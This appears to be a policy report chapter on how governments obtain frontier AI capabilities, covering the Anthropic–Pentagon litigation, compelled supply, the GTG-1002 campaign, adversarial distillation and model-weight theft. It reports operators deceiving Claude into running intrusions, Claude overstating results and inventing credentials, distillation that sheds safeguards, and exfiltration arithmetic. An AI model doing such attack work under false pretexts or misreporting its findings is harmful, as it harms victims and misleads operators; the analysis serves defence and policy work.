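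Even so, the majority had a better argument than a disagreement over two contract clauses would suggest, because Claude's training, unlike those clauses, could stop it from carrying out a task. Anthropic trains Claude on principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. The company might promise the Pentagon every lawful use in good faith and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful surveillance work. Testing would catch some of these refusals but might miss one that occurs during an unusual operation.

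The majority also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says that Katsas credited Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" that would avoid a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude. The court responded to the claim of harm to Anthropic's reputation by noting that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. It also held that a hearing after the decision was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly.

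Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation. Under a broader reading, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction it dislikes, even a lawful one applied in good faith. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports her with a different argument, that the legislative record shows Congress had other threats in mind.

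Henderson's reading seems better. If "manipulate" just means "control", Congress seems to have had little reason to mention sabotage and malicious functions, which would already be covered. The majority's reading also covers a supplier's most basic remedy. The National Law Review notes that the government could designate a software company simply because it can cut off a customer that doesn't pay. A developer that reserves the right to end service if the Pentagon breaks its usage policy has the same ability.

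Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a statute aimed at "hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Supporters included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, as Foretek reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek.

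Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks one is likely here because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in late November.

The exclusion is narrower than Trump's original order. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Steptoe noted in October that the department had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. The exclusion also didn't stop the NSA from using Mythos.

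### What the other developers signed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, which sounded much like Anthropic's limits. But the contract language it released allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The weapons clause applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its policy.

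After criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording in early March. Under it, the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a separate agreement. This brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance. However, the word "intentionally" could still allow surveillance by an agency that collects Americans' messages while looking for foreign ones.

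OpenAI put more weight on technical and practical limits. Each works differently:

- **Cloud-only hosting.** The model runs in a data centre, not on a drone or missile. A weapon that loses its connection therefore can't use it, but a connected system could still send images to the model and act on the answers.
- **OpenAI's own filters.** The company kept control of its refusal training and classifiers. A classifier can block a request to pick a target. It has more trouble with surveillance, because a request to summarise a thousand messages looks the same whether or not a judge approved their collection.
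- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI employees with security clearances help run the system and may notice misuse. They can raise it with their managers or with officials, but secrecy law prevents them from describing it publicly.

The California court describes a leaked memorandum in which Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed to was "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. OpenAI's arrangement was stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because a filter can block a request without a lawsuit, while Anthropic had no way to enforce its two clauses on the Pentagon's networks.

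That advantage lasts only as long as the government lets OpenAI control the filters, and the June memorandum already restricts changes that suppliers make without approval. The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds to the pressure, because if training a model to refuse is "manipulation", running a classifier that blocks requests presumably is too, and OpenAI does both. The Pentagon has shown no sign of wanting to designate OpenAI, but it could now cite the ruling as a precedent in the next negotiation.

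Less is public about the agreements with eight companies that the Pentagon announced in May. They probably all contain the "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth required it in January for every department contract for AI services. In February he told Anthropic that many other vendors "have never raised" its concerns. It is not clear which of the eight kept their own filters or staff on the classified networks.

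The main weakness of contract limits is that the Pentagon easily found other willing suppliers. A developer can refuse to supply its own model for a particular use, but it can't prevent that use if a competitor with a comparable model will sign. Anthropic had more bargaining power over Mythos because, for a time, nobody else could offer the same cyber capabilities, but it did not use that power to keep the model from the NSA.

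### Could the government compel a developer to supply a model?

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, when the US government needed factories to produce for the Korean War. Its first title lets the president require companies to accept national defence orders and put them ahead of other work, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 and its managers jailed for up to a year, and the government can ask a court to order compliance. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic but never did, so no court has decided how it applies to a language model.

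The government could most easily defend an order for a model that the developer already sells. If Anthropic sells Claude to banks, the government could probably require it to serve the Pentagon first. An order that removed the usage policy would be harder to defend. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms" of sale or payment, and Anthropic would argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would answer that a limit on military operations has nothing to do with price or delivery, and that Commerce can direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

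The same rules allow a company to turn down an order for something it does not supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos, which the company uses for testing, seems to fit that description. Mythos itself does not, because Anthropic has supplied it to its Glasswing partners. A developer may therefore weaken its argument for refusing the government by giving a restricted model to selected partners.

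Forced retraining would be the hardest to justify. The act was written to prioritize orders for existing products, and a version of Claude that willingly tracks Americans does not exist yet. Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* that an order to create one would also be unconstitutional. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be her own expression. Anthropic trains Claude using a written set of values, so on this argument the government would be forcing the company to express values it rejects.

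The comparison is reasonable for that kind of training, but not for everything the government might want. Switching off a classifier on a server is more like changing a setting than writing a message. The government might also avoid the issue by ordering the developer to deliver the weights and doing the retraining itself. This would take skilled staff, but it is well within a large state's means. It is unclear whether the act covers such an order, and a court would probably also have to consider the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property.

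Compulsion also has practical limits. Officials can order a company to train a model, but making its researchers do it well is much harder, and many of them could find other jobs. The Pentagon would still depend on the company for every later model. These limits may explain why the Pentagon preferred to punish Anthropic and buy from competitors.

An indirect threat may work better than a formal order. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court stopped Rhode Island officials in 1963 from pressuring distributors to drop certain books. Lin's ruling gives developers some protection against similar pressure. But a company has to be able to afford a lawsuit and the loss of government business while it waits, so a smaller developer might have signed instead of suing. According to the Civil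 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the court in D.C. that the designation put hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars of contracts at risk.

### What Chinese law requires

A Chinese developer has less room to refuse. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for necessary help. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies.

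Lawyers disagree about how far the National Intelligence Law reaches. It doesn't mention AI models or spell out what help an agency can demand, and it requires intelligence agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. A cautious reading is that it obliges a company to answer particular requests but doesn't make every company an arm of the intelligence services. But a developer would have no independent court in which to argue for that reading, and the secrecy duty would in many cases make a public protest like Amodei's illegal.

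Military-civil fusion is a national strategy, not a single law. It aims to let the armed forces use civilian technology and to let civilian industry benefit from military research. The government pursues it through procurement, funding, joint laboratories and the Communist Party's presence inside companies. Many firms take part because the contracts are attractive. The strategy does not by itself oblige a developer to hand over its weights, but it makes an official request more likely and harder to refuse.

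A Chinese developer's usage policy would be a very weak obstacle if the People's Liberation Army wanted a filtered capability. The difference from the United States is one of degree, since the US government also has laws that can compel companies, and officials who are willing to threaten them. But Anthropic was able to refuse publicly, sue the defence secretary and win one of its two cases while continuing to do business. No Chinese AI company is known to have done anything comparable.

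### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues mainly from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut the budget, but neither can dismiss Amodei. If every supplier could add its own moral limits, commanders would have to remember which operations each model could be used for, and a future chief executive might forbid something most Americans support. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Katsas ended his opinion with a similar point, that it is for the president and the secretary to weigh the danger of a model that shuts down against the danger of one that picks the wrong target.

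This is a strong argument against letting a developer interfere in an operation already under way, but a much weaker one for punishing a company that declines to sell. Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A developer also knows things about its product that the customer may not. If an aircraft engine manufacturer warns that an engine will fail above a certain temperature, the air force doesn't normally treat the warning as an attempt to take command. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was largely a warning of this kind. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google.

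The surveillance limit is different because Amodei was objecting to what the law allows, not just to what Claude can do reliably. A developer is entitled to refuse on moral grounds, but the refusal protects the public poorly. It covers only one company's models, the company can drop it for a better contract, and on a classified network the company can't check whether anyone obeys the limit.

Congress could set stronger limits than a contract can. A statute could, for instance, require agencies to get a warrant before using AI to assemble profiles of Americans from purchased data. It would bind every agency and supplier, and it would still apply after a change of defence secretary or chief executive. On weapons, the main American rule is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite that directive, so a developer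 that accepts "any lawful use" accepts whatever the next version permits.

The drawback is that Congress is slow, and courts struggle to review secret programmes even when a statute covers them. Until Congress acts, "any lawful use" terms leave the limits to the officials who want to use the models, which is a good reason to let developers keep refusing, even though the Pentagon can usually find another supplier.

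## Can a foreign state extract capabilities through the developer's own service?

A foreign intelligence service cannot negotiate with Anthropic as the Pentagon did, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. But anyone who opens an account under a false name can send Claude requests. A state could use Claude through such accounts until Anthropic closed them. It could also train its own model on Claude's answers, and Anthropic could not take that model back.

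### Using the model: the GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented case of a state using a model in this way is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, against roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a "handful" of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

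The human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped each network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. The operators made a few important decisions, such as whether to move from scouting to attack and which data to copy out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

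Claude should have refused this work, but the operators lied about who they were and what the work was for. The attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days the company closed accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities.

The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the group's other tools were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing.

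Outsiders have to take much of this account on trust. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own networks. It did not explain how it knew that the group worked for the Chinese state, or how it measured Claude's share of the work. A count of commands would make the model look more important than a count of difficult decisions would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its account ends by recommending AI for cyber defence.

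Still, the company admitted that its safeguards had failed for a time, and the errors it describes reflect poorly on its product. The campaign very probably took place, but the 80 to 90% figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described how government-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used Google's Gemini models, mainly to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code. One Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week, but the model refused to build tools that broke Google's rules. Google had not yet seen any of these groups gain "breakthrough capabilities". The May edition described a shift from early trials to industrial-scale use.

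GTG-1002 used deception to get a filtered capability out of a product already on sale. It did not get anything like Mythos, which came later. A group that tried to deceive Fable 5 in the same way would also face the model's cyber classifiers.

Using someone else's model is also a serious risk for spies, because the developer can examine what they ask it to do. Anthropic found out which organisations the group was attacking and could warn them.

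### How distillation works

A developer copies a model's abilities through its service by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Google, for example, makes its Gemini Flash models this way (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Distillation becomes adversarial when it breaks the terms of use of the teacher's developer.

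The copier first chooses tasks the student does badly, such as fixing bugs in large programs. It sends these to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows. Next it discards the poor answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works. Finally it fine-tunes the student on the remaining tasks and answers.

In this last step, the student goes through each answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability. If *x* is the task and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training changes the student's weights to reduce the sum

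*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

This sum is small when the student assigns high probabilities to the teacher's tokens. In an earlier form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for recognising images and speech, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for all the possible outputs. A customer of a chatbot service usually sees only the words the teacher produced, so each answer contains much less information than the full set of probabilities would.

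The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several answers to one task, and the teacher scores them against a list of criteria. Reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. One advantage is that the student gets corrections on its own mistakes, which the teacher's example answers might never include. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, write that copiers also use the teacher to rank pairs of answers and clean up existing training data.

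A distillation project can be small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case comes from The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters article based on more than 300 Chinese documents.

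Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic method in an April 2025 paper. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be reused many times.

Distillation has limits, however. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that nobody can use it to steal a whole model. Whoever is copying the model still needs chips, capable engineers and a student model that has already learned language and much else, but can use distillation to speed up or skip some stages of the work.

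### What the developers reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying from Claude. According to Anthropic, they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, using services that resell access.

DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out step-by-step reasoning. It also collected inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. Moonshot concentrated on coding, analyzing data, using software tools and operating a computer. MiniMax, which ran by far the largest campaign, wanted Claude's ability to carry out long programming jobs by itself. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model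 within 24 hours.

Sixteen million exchanges sounds like a lot, but the cost was probably modest. Anthropic did not report the length of the exchanges. If they averaged 2,000 tokens, the total was 32 billion tokens. Anthropic's list prices in February 2026 were $15 per million tokens of output for its Sonnet models and $25 for Opus. Even if every token was output, which costs more than input, the bill would have been about $480,000 for Sonnet or $800,000 for Opus. The Sonnet price gives these amounts for the three companies:

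| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens, at 2,000 per exchange | Cost, at $15 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $4,500 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $102,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 26 billion | $390,000 |

The assumed length could easily be wrong. A programming job can involve sending long files back and forth, so the true total might be several times higher. But even at ten times the length, the bill would be only $5 million to $8 million. A state could easily pay that, and would have more trouble getting and keeping the accounts.

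Developers train large models on trillions of words, so 32 billion tokens of answers could not replace that initial training. They could make a large difference to fine-tuning, since 16 million exchanges is about 1,500 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project. DeepSeek's $4,500 worth of answers looks more like an experiment, unless Anthropic missed most of DeepSeek's traffic.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier in a memo to a House of Representatives committee. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers, according to a Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times (2026). It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically and had disguised the source of their requests, according to a Reuters article in The News. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

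Google reported on the same day as OpenAI, describing a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that seemed aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems spotted the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. Wildeford and Bearman count this among the evidence against Chinese companies, but Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world without naming a country. Google also said it had seen no direct attacks on its models by state hacking groups in 2025.

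The accusations continued through the year. Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. By September, Anthropic's count of suspected exchanges had reached nearly 200 million, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Part of that increase could come from better detection of copying.

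### Research linked to the Chinese army

The developers that Anthropic accused are commercial companies. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. It found that researchers tied to the People's Liberation Army, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were also working on distillation, and that some of the resulting models were for surveillance, policing or cyber operations.

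The experiments with American models were mostly small, and the models were old. Members of one army unit, possibly part of the force that controls China's missiles, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models to summarise computer code. They found no significant difference in the quality of the summaries. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, collected eight answers to each question from InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

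Both teams may have used OpenAI's models in a way the company forbids, since its current policies require approval for national security work. But neither obtained a dangerous capability by doing so, because OpenAI let anyone use its models to summarise code.

Other papers in the review contain ideas but no working system. For example, researchers at the army's engineering university surveyed attacks on models' safeguards and proposed distilling knowledge of such attacks into small, fast tools. Cheung also writes that an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group used distillation to build tools for intelligence collection and malware detection, but the paper he cites is, judging by its title, a survey of how language models can help analyse cyber threats.

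The work closest to practical use is for street cameras. Engineers elsewhere in the same group shrank large security models to run on a camera's own processor and identify faces in poor light. Cheung does not report whether any city has installed the smaller models, and he notes that most of the research on public security seems to start from Chinese models.

Three of his notes also don't seem to match his text. He describes an experiment in which instructions hidden in pictures of tanks and warships misled GPT-4o and Claude, but the note lists a paper on attacking watermarks. The note for his claim about removing watermarks lists a paper on classifying text with limited hardware, and the note for a classifier distilled from Claude to monitor social media lists a paper on hidden instructions in military command systems. The three notes were probably just swapped. Several publication years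 also differ between the text and the notes.

Cheung also presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as research on hiding distillation attacks from a model's defences. According to his own note, though, the paper is about federated learning, in which several parties train one model together without sharing their data. Its method uses distillation to help hide a backdoor that one party has planted. This has little to do with copying a commercial model through its service, so the mismatch affects the argument itself.

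The review is good evidence that researchers with army ties study distillation and have tried it on American models. It does not identify any military system in service that was trained on outputs from Claude or GPT. Cheung points out that papers appear one or two years after the work and that China has reasons to keep its best results secret, so the army may well be further along than its publications suggest, though how much further is unknown.

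The army may not need to distill models itself. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* refers to dozens of army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. If DeepSeek improved those models with answers from Claude or GPT, the army benefits by buying from DeepSeek.

### What can a copier learn about abilities that the service refuses?

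Distillation copies answers, so it cannot directly copy an ability that the service never offers. The public cannot query Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Cyber, so it cannot collect their answers. A state would first have to gain access to the restricted programme, perhaps through a partner's contractor, as some unauthorised users of Mythos reportedly did.

What a copier can get from a filtered model depends on how the service handles dangerous requests. If a classifier blocks a request, the copier gets nothing to train on. If Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, the copier gets the older model's answer, and a student model trained on such answers would learn at most what Opus 4.8 can do. If the model itself refuses, training on the refusal would teach the student to refuse as well.

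But a filter works by subject, and harmless and dangerous subjects can require many of the same skills. Cyberattack and defence both involve close reading of code, and a long attack needs the same planning and tool use as a long programming job. Moonshot and MiniMax were reportedly after these skills. Research finds that training a weaker model on a stronger model's harmless answers can still raise the weaker model's dangerous abilities. The danger is probably greatest in cybersecurity, because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming, which no developer could block without ruining its product.

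The withheld models are therefore still better than anything a copier can build from their public versions, but the copier can use those versions to improve its own model. A state could also train the improved model further on simulated networks, without using the developer's model again.

Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the original. This is true of classifiers, because distillation trains a model on the original's answers, and classifiers are not part of those answers. The claim is also plausible for refusal training, but Anthropic has not published a test of a distilled model. Just Security writes more cautiously that research "suggests" distillation can weaken safety training.

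The student model's developer can also add safeguards. DeepSeek evidently wanted its models to avoid some subjects, though its main concern seems to have been Chinese politics. Inherited refusals would not restrict a military for long, since it could remove them by fine-tuning.

### Is the effect overstated?

American officials make the strongest claims about distillation. One official familiar with July talks between the US and Chinese governments told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

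Toner's view is closer to theirs. She thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that this is unlikely to be the main reason for their progress. She also warned senators that a narrow focus on distillation could distract from hacking and insider theft, and that measures against distillation would also affect some legitimate customers.

Wildeford and Bearman support sanctions, but they call the size of the gain from training a student model on a teacher model's answers "unclear and disputed", because those answers can interact unpredictably with the student's other training data and don't always improve the student. A reader complained under their article that this admission fits poorly with the alarm in the rest of it, which seems fair.

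The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove where a model's abilities came from. Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July, and it did almost as well as the best American models on several tests. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology director, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

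A model that calls itself Claude has probably learned from text that Claude wrote. But such text is common online, so the model's use of the name doesn't prove that Moonshot collected the text through false accounts. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers criticised the lack of evidence for the accusation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

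The dates also weaken the strongest version of the claim. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale only on 9 June and suspended it for about two weeks from 12 June, so Moonshot would have had roughly three weeks to use it before presenting K3. That may be enough time to collect answers for some late fine-tuning, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on such a large model earlier. It could have distilled older Claude models by then. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

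According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which cites Bloomberg, Anthropic said in September that Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts to pass nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's users to Claude, and had presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic believes Moonshot then trained Kimi on those answers. If this is right, a Chinese official who asked Kimi about something sensitive may have sent the question to Anthropic.

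In the same month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

China's commerce ministry has said such accusations have no factual or legal basis. In the July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. Cheung cites a Chinese legal scholar, Han Shuo, who argues that copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does, so the American developers' bans on distillation are practically unenforceable. Han proposes that China let its developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies object.

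Critics in the West also suspect the American developers' motives. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported and which hold back its Chinese competitors. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) says that Google presents itself in its report as both victim and hero, and calls the company's talk of intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded". Others find the complaints ironic, since American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. The headline of Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) includes the joke "How the turn tables".

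The charge of hypocrisy is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether a foreign army could benefit from copied skills. The suspicion of lobbying is more relevant because the developers hold nearly all the evidence and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic replies that it identified the three companies with "high confidence", using network addresses and other account data, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services.

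Anthropic also argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, leading people to conclude wrongly that chip controls have failed. This may be true, but Anthropic could use the same argument to defend the controls however quickly China advanced.

American developers made distillation harder in the autumn, and the effect on a Chinese developer is better evidence that distillation matters. The Business Times reported in November that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had delayed a new model partly because of safeguards against distillation. The delay suggests that the answers Z.AI got from American models were more than a convenience.

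However, the United States was also restricting Chinese access to chips at the time, so the two effects are hard to separate. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects losing answers from American models to slow the fine-tuning for interim releases. For the next generation of large models, he thinks the shortage of computing power will matter more.

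## Can a state steal the model itself?

A state that stole the weights of Claude or GPT would have the original model, including abilities the developer offers to nobody, rather than the imitation that distillation produces. The most capable intelligence services could probably do this, because the leading developers seem to have built their defences mainly against criminals and dishonest employees. But nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the secret weights of a leading model.

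### What a copy is worth

A stolen copy comes without the developer's classifiers and account checks, and the thief can train away its refusals. The developer can't switch the copy off or warn victims the way Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 would not have affected anyone with a stolen copy.

Stolen weights are also better for distillation than access to the developer's service, because the thief can see the probability of every possible next token and generate as many answers as their chips allow, without needing fake accounts.

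The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights to use a stolen model: computing power to run it, and its architecture, meaning the plan of how the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is far smaller and more employees need to know it. A thief might also work it out from the weights.

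Running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND estimated that running one costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, and cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. At that rate, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for $78 million.

The thief needs suitable chips to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes, which leaves little room for the text the model is working on. A hacking unit could manage with a few such servers, but an army that wanted the model for all its officers would need many more and might have trouble getting them.

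A state that steals a model also needs engineers who can spread it across the chips, write the software that runs it and build the tools it uses. China has plenty of them, but a state without its own AI industry might find this work harder than the theft.

A stolen model also becomes outdated quickly: a thief who took Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have been two versions behind by September. The old copy would still work, but defenders with newer models would be finding and fixing many of the flaws it could exploit. A state that wanted to keep up would have to steal again every few months or keep hidden access to the developer's network.

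### Getting a terabyte out

The size of the weights gives the developer some protection. If a model has *N* parameters of *b* bits each, and the thief can send out *r* bits a second, copying it takes

*t* = *N* × *b* / *r*

seconds. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each are 8 trillion bits. The time depends on the speed of the connection:

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
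| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 2.5 years |

At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy the model over a weekend, before staff returned on Monday. At 1 megabit a second, the copying would take three months, which would give the security team longer to notice, and the developer might have released a better model by then. A thief could halve these times by storing each parameter in 4 bits, though this usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

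The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought a developer could impose them without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would be both ineffective and very disruptive. Both views have some basis. Suppose a server writes 10,000 tokens a second for its customers, at about four bytes each. It needs to send out only 0.32 megabits a second, and a thief who used all of that capacity would need about 289 days to copy the terabyte. Customers would get no answers during that time, so somebody would notice the problem. But a large developer has many servers, and a thief who controlled 100 of them could finish in about three days unless the developer also limited their total output. Limits would also have to be much higher for models that produce images or video.

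A software limit on how fast data can leave does little to stop an attacker who has taken over the software. For its higher security levels, RAND therefore calls for hardware that cannot send data faster than the limit. Someone could still carry the weights out on a one-terabyte drive that fits in a pocket, so developers also have to search rooms for unauthorised devices and keep phones and laptops away from the machines that store the weights.

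### The five security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from attacks on outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then divided attackers into five classes, by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defined a security level (SL) that should stop each class. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later study from the same organisation, use the same classes:

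| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals for several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services, in a standard operation | 100 specialists for a year | $10 million |
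| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists for several years | $1 billion |

The insiders in the third row have much less money and expertise than a criminal group, but they already have access. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year, so a developer could face one without being a top priority for Beijing or Moscow. The budgets may make theft look more expensive than it is. RAND points out that a state reuses its hacking tools, which makes each additional operation much cheaper.

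At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when customers are using the model. Everyone who enters is supervised, and engineers mathematically verify the most important hardware. SL5 has eight independent layers of defence, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. Technicians can't connect an outside device to make repairs, even if the service stays down as a result.

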